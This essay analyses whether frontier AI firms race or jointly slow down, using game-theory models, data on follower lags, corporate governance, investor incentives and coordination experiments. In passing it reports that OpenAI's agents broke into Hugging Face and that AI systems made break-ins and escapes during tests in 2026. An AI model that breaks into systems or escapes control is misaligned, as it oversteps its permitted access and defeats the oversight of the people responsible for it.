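Whether this could happen to AI firms depends on how long detection takes compared with how soon a disaster is likely. In the example, the chance of disaster is 63% per unit of time if anyone is racing. If the real danger were 20% a year, one unit would be about four and a half years, and the harmful range of detection delays would be about two and a half to ten years. A firm would probably find out sooner that a rival had stopped. If the danger were 20% a month, and the other rates rose in proportion, the harmful range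 would be about two and a half to ten months. Delays that long are easier to imagine when a company keeps a training run secret.

The model also overstates what a firm loses by stopping first, because real firms can start again, as OpenAI did after 11 days. If no rival followed, the firm would lose some time but could rejoin the race. Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat of restarting could help firms stop earlier, but could also sustain races that go further than perfectly informed, rational firms would otherwise let them.

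### How long leaders can wait for a follower

The two firms in *Racing to Ruin* start level, so one can keep advancing the frontier after the other stops. Many of the real firms that might refuse to stop are months behind. In the models in *Racing to Ruin* and *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, only the most advanced firm creates danger, so a firm that started behind would add none until it overtook the firms that had stopped.

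Suppose a follower is seven months behind the leaders and moves as fast as they would if they raced. If the leaders stop completely, it catches them after seven months. If they slow to half speed, it catches them after 14 months, during which they make the progress they would have made in seven months at full speed. In both cases, they are then seven months behind where they would have been at full speed. Whether the leaders stop or only slow down, the total delay they can accumulate before the follower catches them equals their lead.

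The research institute Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In October 2025, it put the average lag of open models at about three months. If these averages still hold after the rapid progress of 2026, the leaders could gain roughly three to seven months for safety work before these followers caught up. That would be useful, but well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. If the firm that would not stop were one of the top firms, the others could gain at most the typical lead of about seven weeks.

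Like Epoch's other rankings, these estimates leave out unreleased models. They may also understate how much followers depend on the leaders. A follower that trains on the outputs of the best models has less to copy once the leaders stop. If it could then advance only half as fast, a seven-month lead would last 14 months. But a follower that stole the leader's model would catch up at once.

When the follower catches up, it may be more dangerous than the leaders were at the same level of capability, because it has taken less care. The months of waiting reduce this danger only if they produce safety methods that the follower is willing to use. Open models can also enable serious misuse while still well behind the frontier, because users can remove their safeguards and developers cannot recall them after release.

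One racer might also leave much of the benefit of restraint intact if each firm were a separate source of danger. If six firms contributed equally to the danger, five could remove five sixths of it by stopping. But restraint can then become a prisoner's dilemma, as in the public-goods example. When one racer can eliminate the whole benefit, firms need more trust in one another but have less to gain by racing while the others stop.

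Fudenberg and Koh suggest that if one firm stopped, the others might race for longer, because the race would be safer for them. This could happen when a firm just behind the leader adds almost as much danger as the leader does.

### Unwilling or unconvinced

While everyone is racing, a firm that will never stop looks the same as one that would stop if it trusted its rivals. In the low-trust zone, two rational firms race forever, and each looks to the other like a firm that will never stop.

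Among the heads of companies building advanced models, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has been the most prominent dissenter from a joint slowdown. Three days after Amodei's September essay, he wrote that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to move at whatever pace it needs to train its models safely, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months and added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." He took the same position later that month, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

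His reasons are partly commercial. He argues that people will not want agents that ignore their instructions, and that companies face liability if their models cause harm. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports that he expects trust and alignment to set companies' models apart. If his argument holds for every danger, the game is harmony, because the safest speed is also the most profitable whatever rivals do. But customers can reward only the safety they notice, and an agent that does what its user wants may still harm somebody else. Liability is also limited to what a company can pay.

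Zuckerberg said that Meta had a good version of Muse a few months before the launch but that he held it back to get privacy and security right and to make a better product, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision*. This delay does not show whether Meta would join a slowdown, because it could have kept training its next models at full speed in the meantime.

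He has also committed Meta to using the "significant majority" of its computing power to serve people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. This would limit research more directly, but perhaps not by much. A company that devoted 60% of its computing power to serving customers could still use up to 40% for research, compared with 50% for the racing firms in Gan's baseline.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence division, sounds more willing to act jointly. In November, he wrote that keeping people in control would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* notes that he did not say whether Meta was on that path, and Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) notes that he proposed no specific changes. He did say that the path was "not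 inevitable" and cited the Muse delay as evidence of Meta's concern for safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

Meta may therefore be neither a committed racer nor a firm waiting for assurance. Zuckerberg accepts that a lab should slow down when its own models require it, but he rejects making one company's pace depend on another's. If he means it, Anthropic cannot persuade Meta to slow down by going first, but Meta might stop for its own reasons, such as an accident.

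Musk's record at xAI looks more like distrust. In March 2023, the same month he set up xAI, he signed a Future of Life Institute open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In September 2026, he agreed with Amodei but then predicted that research was unlikely to slow. He may have wanted everyone to stop but expected nobody to, or he may have wanted his rivals to stop while he caught up. SpaceX's plan to more than triple its investment in 2027 fits either explanation.

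There is less evidence about Chinese developers, and their statements differ. Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, alongside companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money, which implies that it would go faster if it could.

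None of these statements is about what a Chinese company would do if the American leaders slowed down. Wu's ambition is no stronger than that of American executives who have backed pacing, so it does not show that Alibaba is a committed racer. A Chinese developer also has a particular reason to distrust its American rivals, since Hassabis and Amodei both discussed slowing down on the condition that China either stopped too or fell out of the race. A company that expects its rivals to shut it out gains little by waiting for them.

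### Outpacing the racer

A bigger lead gives the leading firms more time to hold back, but they must race first to build one by their own efforts. A firm that raced for a year to add three months to its lead would accept a year of extra danger to gain three months for safety work.

Slowing the follower would let the leaders slow down without losing their lead. Amodei's September plan would include strict limits on exports of AI chips, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Suppose such limits cut the follower's speed to half of what the leaders could reach. If the leaders stopped, a seven-month lead would last 14 months. If they slowed to half speed instead, the follower would never catch them. They could keep to that pace for as long as the limits worked, which is much better than using up their lead in a single pause.

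But export limits don't restrain Meta or xAI, which buy their chips in the United States. The limits also treat a distrustful foreign developer like a committed racer, and may convince it that the Americans intend to win rather than stop. Even if that made it determined to race, the leaders would be safer while the limits held it back. If the limits failed, the leaders would be worse off, because they would face a racer that might earlier have agreed to stop.

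### Buying it in

A firm that races for money should stop if somebody pays it more than it gains by racing. In the deadlock example with a 2% chance of misalignment, a firm gains 0.80 by racing while its rival holds back, and the rival loses 0.38. The rival would therefore lose more by paying the racer to stop than by letting it race. If the racer did the same damage to each of several restrained firms, three of them would lose 1.14 in total, so together they could pay it enough to stop and still be better off.

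Each of the three would prefer that the other two pay, so paying a firm to stop creates its own free-rider problem. It also gives other firms a reason to threaten to race. The sums would be large. Expansión reports that Meta invested about $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI in June 2025, in a deal that also brought it Wang. That was only part of what Meta spent to compete, and it would presumably want much more to stop.

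A struggling firm might settle for less than winning the race. thezvi, in *AI #196*, suggests that SpaceX should probably give up trying to build the best models and earn money from its data centres instead. The company would then profit from its rivals' success and have less reason to overtake them. But if the firms that rented its computing power used it for research, the race would have fewer competitors and the leader would advance faster. The remedy therefore requires a limit on what those firms do with the computing power.

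OpenAI's 2018 charter describes another way for a firm to gain a stake in a rival's success. It commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A firm that joined the leader would share its success, so it would no longer gain by cutting safety to win. This works only if the trailing firm trusts the leader and admits that it is behind. Competition authorities might also object to the two firms joining.

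None of these deals would attract a firm whose owner wants to win for its own sake or believes that only his company can build AI safely. A payment also wouldn't be enough for a firm that races only because it distrusts its rivals, since it already prefers joint restraint and needs evidence about them more than it needs money.

### Binding it

A rule with effective penalties stops a firm committed to racing, so distrustful firms no longer have to worry about that firm. Amodei argues that only a law can ensure widespread compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

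The voluntary White House accord of September includes the main American firms that might refuse to stop. SpaceX and Meta were among the companies that met administration officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal controls in place by the end of January 2027. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. None of this limits how fast they train, so the accord shows only that Meta will accept shared rules about safety checks, a smaller concession than accepting a shared limit on speed.

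A common ceiling on capability would require more of the firms. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that Altman said he hoped the field could agree to them. Such a ceiling would restrain the leaders first. A follower could keep racing within the rules and would threaten the agreement only once it reached the ceiling.

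The leaders could therefore start without the follower's consent and use their lead to obtain it. If the ceiling were at their present level and the follower were seven months behind, they would have about seven months to persuade it, pay it or get a government to make it comply. If none of that worked, they would have to decide whether to exceed the ceiling themselves or let the follower pass them.

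## Founders, investors and employees as the people who decide

The game theory models treat a firm as one player with one set of payoffs, but the people who own, run and staff a company gain different amounts if it wins and lose different amounts in a catastrophe. Even if they agree on how dangerous the technology is, one can face a prisoner's dilemma while another faces an assurance game. Whether the firm races or holds back then depends on who makes the final decision. Mark Zuckerberg could make that decision alone at Meta, but nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic could.

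### One danger, several games

Suppose everyone at two rival firms puts the chance of a misaligned system at 20%. In the LessWrong model, let winning be worth 1 to each person, losing −1 and joint restraint 0. In that role, an investor can lose only the money invested, so a catastrophe counts for 1. A founder also stands to lose his life and everyone he knows, which might count for 9. An employee has as much to lose as the founder but owns far fewer shares, so a catastrophe might count for 18 relative to what he gains by winning. These weights are only illustrative.

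| Who decides | Races alone (T) | Both race (P) | Holds back alone (S) | Game | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor in one firm | 0.6 | −0.2 | −1.0 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| Founder who thinks his own system is safer | 0.2 | −1.2 | −2.6 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| Founder who thinks both systems equally dangerous | −1.0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Assurance game | 44% |
| Employee with a small shareholding | −2.8 | −3.6 | −4.4 | Assurance game | 22% |

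The founder in the second row estimates the risk from his own system at 8% and from his rival's at 20%. Both founders care equally about survival and differ only in how much they trust themselves.

### Who controls the votes

At most companies, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and fire the chief executive. Technology founders often keep control by holding shares with extra votes. OpenAI and Anthropic have given bodies with a public purpose the power to choose most directors.

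| Firm | Who can choose a majority of the directors |
|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg, who had about 61% of the votes in 2025 |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Elon Musk, who had about 79% of SpaceX's votes before it listed in June 2026 |
| Google (part of Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together have just over half of the votes |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the seven directors |

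Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind but does not control Alphabet, so when he said at Davos that he would support a joint pause, he could not commit the company to one.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares Anthropic's share structure with those of founder-controlled companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders share a special class of stock with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to cast that 50.1%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four founders can outvote all outside shareholders combined on these matters. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that, according to two people familiar with the plan, it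 was meant to help insulate the founders from shareholder pressure.

Anthropic's trust is supposed to have five members with no financial interest in the company. A trustee without shares gains nothing when Anthropic wins customers, so one who cared only about avoiding a catastrophe should favor holding back even if there were only a small chance that rivals would too. But NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly and would have to work through the directors it elects. thezvi adds that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Employees get their votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and can vote only on certain matters.

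On paper, the OpenAI Foundation has firmer control. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation kept only about a quarter of the shares, but it can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security questions.

### Founders who trust themselves most

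A hired chief executive who slowed down alone and lost the lead might lose his job. Nobody can fire Zuckerberg for that, so he can hold back for longer. He can also keep racing even if his directors, investors and staff all want him to stop.

Anthropic's founders each have about $20 billion at stake at the offer price. They also have reputations to protect, and they would lose less prestige from a joint slowdown than from falling behind alone.

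People's belief that their own company is the safest is harder to deal with than greed. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote that people there understand the risks well but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must build the technology themselves. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries his posts in Turkish.

A person may mean by this that rivals will not hold back. He may then be in an assurance game with low confidence, and evidence of their restraint could change his mind. If he instead means that rivals would build dangerous systems while his own company would build a safe one, he wants to race even against a rival that has stopped, and it would take evidence about his own systems to change his mind. In the example, a founder who raised his estimate of his own system's danger from 8% to more than 10% would no longer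 want to race alone, however little he trusted the rival's engineering. The break-ins and escapes during tests in 2026 are evidence of this kind, though a founder might attribute them to faults he has since fixed.

A founder's confidence threshold also depends on how much he minds losing. If losing were worth 0 instead of −1 to the founder in the third row, his threshold would fall from 44% to 29%. Moran reports that at Anthropic's listing, Amodei said the goal was to improve the industry "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing at any given time". According to Hindustan Times, he also promised that day to take as long as necessary to make systems safe and not to bend to business or political pressure. Outside shareholders cannot force him to keep or break that promise.

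If fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days in a row, the founders' special share expires after a 450-day transition, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. thezvi expects the trust to run the company from then on.

### Investors before and after a listing

An investor with money in a single firm wants it to race, for the reason given in the first row of the table. An investor who plans to sell soon has even less reason to worry about later losses, because whoever buys the shares will bear them.

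A company about to sell shares gets a better price if it is growing quickly, so a slowdown costs it most just before a listing. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but said it might wait, because some things it wanted to do were probably easier as a private company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in September, calling the year an "ill-advised moment" and a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade unacceptable. His finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told staff in August that OpenAI would be public in 2027, Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) reports. She said the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it flexibility. By waiting, OpenAI avoids having to impress the stock market for now, but it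 still has to satisfy the private investors who are paying for its losses.

Anthropic listed on 19 November and announced its training delay 11 days later. This timing is what one would expect if the coming share sale had made a slowdown expensive, but Anthropic has not said when it decided on the delay. The financial pressure against slowing down also remains. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most earlier shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell all their shares, and the founders up to 365. A slowdown that lowered the share price in the spring of 2027 would therefore cost staff and early backers money.

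The law does not oblige Anthropic to race for its shareholders. Delaware law gives directors wide discretion over strategy even in ordinary companies, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The filing warns investors that this purpose could lead the company to delay or abandon opportunities. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares as a result.

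This duty makes a slowdown easier to defend but does little to force one. Only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue directors for striking the wrong balance. Members of the public who would be harmed in an accident cannot sue on that ground.

### Investors who own part of several rivals

Someone who owns shares in two competing firms gains much less when one takes the other's customers, because part of the profit comes out of the same pocket. Economists call this common ownership. Let λ be the weight that the people running a firm give to its rival's payoff, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they count it as much as their own. Racing alone is then worth T + λS to them, and joint restraint is worth R + λR. They prefer joint restraint if

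**λ > (T − R) / (R − S)**

For the investor in the table, the right-hand side is 0.6, so any weight between 0.6 and 1 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. At a weight of 0.8, the confidence threshold is 44%. At 1, the customers one firm wins and the other loses cancel out, leaving only the shared danger.

José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that common ownership had raised American airline fares by 3% to 7%, but other economists dispute their method. Nobody appears to have measured how common ownership affects the speed of AI development.

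Several large companies own stakes in more than one frontier firm, and Google owns part of Anthropic, a direct competitor. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offer price, and that Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those who bought shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring, and Amazon and Nvidia invested in OpenAI in early 2026.

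Google's stake in Anthropic is too small to change Google's game. The stake is worth more than $100 billion, which is at least 7% to 9% of Anthropic, depending on whether one counts stock options and similar claims. Google therefore loses about 7 to 9 cents on its shares for each dollar of value it takes from Anthropic, or somewhat more if its stake is well above $100 billion. That corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.1, far below 0.6. The stake gives Anthropic no similar reason to compete less aggressively with Google, because Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares, as thezvi explains.

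These investors also sell to the firms they invest in. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, whether it uses them or not. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic also expects to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business, so Musk's company earns money from a rival's growth. A slowdown would leave signed contracts in place but shrink later ones.

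Ordinary savers have a better reason to prefer joint restraint. Anthropic could soon qualify for the Nasdaq-100 index, and funds that track the index would then own it along with Alphabet and Meta. Such a fund gains little when one of these companies takes customers from another, and a catastrophe could destroy the rest of its holdings too. But common ownership strengthens the case for speed if racing makes the whole market grow and the danger is small. In the earlier deadlock example, someone who owned both firms would get 0.42 if the firms raced and nothing if they held back. The founders of Alphabet and Meta can outvote these funds, and at Anthropic the founders and the trust can.

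### November 2023 at OpenAI

OpenAI has shown that formal control of a company can confer little actual power. On 17 November 2023, the board of its nonprofit parent dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to do this, and Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, had no vote.

Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him soon left the board.

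The employees had money at stake as well as loyalty to Altman, since a planned share sale would have let them cash out at a valuation of about $86 billion. Their threat to resign also depended on coordination, because a researcher who resigned alone would have lost his job and changed nothing. But each could see colleagues signing and had an offer from Microsoft, so joining in carried little risk.

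A law firm that reviewed the crisis for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused Sam Altman's dismissal. Staff might therefore react differently to a board that halted training after a serious accident. But the OpenAI Foundation would now have to expect that such an order might fail if staff and investors resisted it together.

### What employees have asked for

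On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that companies may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. It says every company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

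In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi stresses that the employees' open letter asks for the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now. People who disagreed about the present danger could all sign it, and it had 1,224 signatures within about a day.

Many of the signatories were senior. They included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Amodei was the only chief executive among the first 20 people listed on the site.

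*Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work on pacing led by the US government, and that Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply. According to 凤凰网's *想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped word the statement, so employees who signed it there were not defying the company.

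The letter also does not show what most employees want. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 staff in September, so even if every signatory had worked there, they would have made up less than a quarter of the company. Signatories give up little by asking a government for tools, and the request is consistent with either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* reports a personal comment by Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, who wrote that it is by default in companies' interest to "push the accelerator all the way down", even if that is not best for humanity. He was describing a company whose interests differ from those of the people in it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, said the statement helped to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Researchers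 who had worried in private could now see how many others were worried too, including at rival firms.

### A resignation that cost something

Besides signing, Coxon quit Anthropic on 8 September, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Kim reports that when he quit, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had been at Anthropic for four months and would have started to own his shares in the company after six, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

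Giving up his Anthropic shares makes the whistleblower's sincerity easier to believe, but it is weaker evidence that he is right. He told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, and that his concern was where the industry was heading. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he kept a financial interest in the industry.

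Coxon's own view fits an assurance game, because he was optimistic about coordination and thought that warnings such as the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement between American companies more feasible. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger was not reported to be leaving. A researcher who shares Coxon's fears might stay because they can do more for safety inside the company, or because they have more to lose by leaving.

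Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his essay on pacing and Altman endorsed the idea. Bloomberg says the resignation helped bring fears of extinction into the mainstream that week. But Altman said OpenAI had already been discussing pacing for weeks, so Coxon may have affected the timing more than the decision.

### Whether staff can change the firm's game

A firm can be in a prisoner's dilemma while most of its people are in an assurance game. This happens whenever someone like the investor or the self-confident founder in the table has the final say. The employees would hold back if they thought a rival was at least 22% likely to do the same, but they don't make the decision.

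Employees can change a firm's payoffs by threatening to leave, because few people know how to train a frontier model. The threat is weak while every firm is racing, since a researcher who quits one racing company in protest will mostly get offers from others. It becomes stronger once a rival holds back and can hire the people who leave.

Suppose a firm that races against a restrained rival loses staff worth c, and the rival gains the same amount. For the investor in the table, T falls to 0.6 − c and S rises to −1 + c. P stays at −0.2 because when both firms race, staff have no restrained firm to move to. If c is above 0.6, the investor no longer wants to race alone, and the game becomes an assurance game. When c is 0.7, the confidence threshold is 50%. If c is above 0.8, the investor does best by holding back whatever the rival does.

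A company would suffer a loss worth 60% of the prize only if its staff left en masse, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. A few resignations would do far less damage. A restrained firm would also need enough money and computing power to employ everyone who left. Unvested shares discourage people from leaving, and a company that expected an exodus could offer its staff more. Staff who believe that their own employer is the safest would not want to leave anyway.

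At Meta and xAI, even a threat on that scale would work only if it persuaded Zuckerberg or Musk. At OpenAI and Anthropic, staff could also strengthen a board that wanted to slow down by saying in advance that they would not walk out if it did.

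## Whether firms misread what their rivals want

A firm whose owners, directors and staff all want to slow down still has to judge whether its rivals want to. If it wrongly concludes that they don't, it may race against a firm that would have slowed down too. When two firms make this mistake about each other, they behave as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, even though both prefer joint restraint to any other outcome.

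### How two willing firms end up racing

Suppose each firm would most like both to hold back, but believes that the other would most like to race alone:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm A's own ranking** | Both hold back | A races alone | Both race | A holds back alone |
| **What A thinks B's ranking is** | B races alone | Both hold back | Both race | B holds back alone |
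| **Firm B's own ranking** | Both hold back | B races alone | Both race | B holds back alone |
| **What B thinks A's ranking is** | A races alone | Both hold back | Both race | A holds back alone |

Firm A mistakenly concludes that racing is B's dominant strategy. It expects B to race, so it races too, and B reasons the same way about A. Both get the payoff for mutual racing (P) when both could have had the payoff for mutual restraint (R). An outsider sees two firms racing, as in a real prisoner's dilemma.

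Firms may wrongly treat a rival's racing as evidence that it is tempted to race alone. Suppose A thinks it equally likely that B is tempted to race alone or that B prefers joint restraint but distrusts A. If A realises that B would race in either case, it learns nothing from seeing B race. But A knows its own good intentions and may assume that B knows them too. It might then expect a B that preferred joint restraint to hold back 60% of the time. Seeing B race once would raise A's estimate that B is tempted from 50% to 71%, and seeing it race again would raise the estimate to 86%. B meanwhile makes the same mistake about A.

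Knowing what a rival wants may not be enough to end the race. Firm A might be 80% sure that firm B likes joint restraint best, but think that B would still be only 50% likely to hold back in that case, because B distrusts A. A would then see a 40% chance that B holds back, which is too low if A needs 44% to hold back itself.

### The nuclear arms race as a perceptual dilemma

The psychologist Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, called this situation a perceptual dilemma. He was writing about the nuclear arms race, which game theorists had usually modelled as a prisoner's dilemma. He drew on surveys of US senators and of people standing in for Soviet political leaders, and on public statements by American and Soviet politicians. He concluded that the two sides saw the payoffs differently and that neither saw them accurately.

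Plous developed the argument in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 1988, and later set out three conditions in *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993). Both sides most prefer mutual arms reductions, both see disarming while the other arms as the worst outcome, and each believes that the other would most like to arm alone. For the 1993 paper, he asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders wanted, and he took their answers as further support.

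These surveys are better evidence of what people believed than of what the superpowers would have done. No Soviet leader answered the 1985 questions, senators may have described themselves as more peaceful than they were, and foreign legislators could only guess. Plous also accepts that both sides' preferences resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War. If he is right about the later years, the two sides stayed suspicious of each other after the game that justified it had changed, much as the tenants in Conitzer's candle example kept their old habits.

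Nobody appears to have asked the heads of frontier firms Plous's questions. What Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos fits the rankings the table gives for each firm itself, but a tempted firm would say the same. AI executives know one another far better than Cold War leaders did. Anthropic's founders used to work at OpenAI, and researchers often move between rivals. This familiarity makes simple misunderstanding less likely, but it also means some of the distrust may rest on experience.

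### Coordination failure without any misreading

Laboratory experiments show that people can fail to cooperate even when they know that everyone has the same payoffs. The economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the best-known example in 1990. In groups of 14 to 16, each person chose a number from 1 to 7. A person's earnings rose with the group's lowest number and fell with their own. Each person earned $1.30 for the round if everyone chose 7, and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Someone who chose 7 while another person chose 1 earned only $0.10.

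In the first round, 31% of participants chose 7 and 2% chose 1. By the tenth, 72% chose 1. Nobody could gain by choosing a lower number when the rest of the group chose 7, so the temptation to defect doesn't explain the decline. But when the same two people played the game together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7.

The confidence threshold helps to explain the difference. A person choosing between 7 and 1 needs to be 50% sure that everyone else will choose 7. With one partner, that means being 50% sure of that partner, but with 14 others who each decide independently, it means being about 95% sure of each.

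Talking can help players cooperate. In a two-player game that Russell Cooper and three fellow economists reported on in 1992, a safe choice earned 800 points whatever the partner did, while a cooperative choice earned 1,000 points if the partner also cooperated and nothing otherwise. Without messages, pairs almost always settled on the safe choice. When both players could first announce their intentions, both cooperated about nine times in ten, and when only one could, about half the time. But players in this game, unlike racing AI firms, gained nothing by misleading a partner.

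Distrust can have the same effect in a model of an AI race. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) study developers who can go faster by ignoring safety but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. The developers tend to copy whatever strategy earns more. In a short race where unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, once the chance of a setback exceeds 33%, everyone does better if all developers are safe, but unsafe development still prevails until the chance reaches 78%.

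Up to about 67%, the same payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer gains by racing against a safe rival. Between 67% and 78%, it no longer does, so the developers are in an assurance game, and unsafe development prevails only because it is risk dominant.

### An experiment framed as an AI race

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han reported an experiment based on this model in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other company. In each round, safe development moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it one and a half steps. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and the two split the prize if they tied.

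A winner could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if the winner had always been unsafe, and proportionally lower if it had sometimes been safe. A company that finished behind had no risk of a setback, however unsafe it had been.

A single round of this game is a deadlock, but the prize and the risk of a setback can change the game over a whole race. If each player had to be always safe or always unsafe, the expected payoffs would be:

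| Maximum risk | R | T | P | S | Game | Confidence threshold | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock | None | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | Assurance game | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | Assurance game | 3% | 56% |

A prisoner's dilemma would arise only at maximum risks between about 13% and 51%, which the experiment did not include.

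Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%. They found no difference, even though the confidence threshold in the simplified game falls from 68% to 3%. People at 10% were less safe than either of the other groups, by about a third of a standard deviation. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict how they played.

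This does not show that participants misread each other. They could change their choice every round, so a player facing a rival who was always safe could be unsafe once, finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. Over nine rounds, doing so raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 99, even with a maximum risk of 90%. Some participants may therefore have been unsafe because they wanted the whole prize rather than because they feared their rival would be unsafe.

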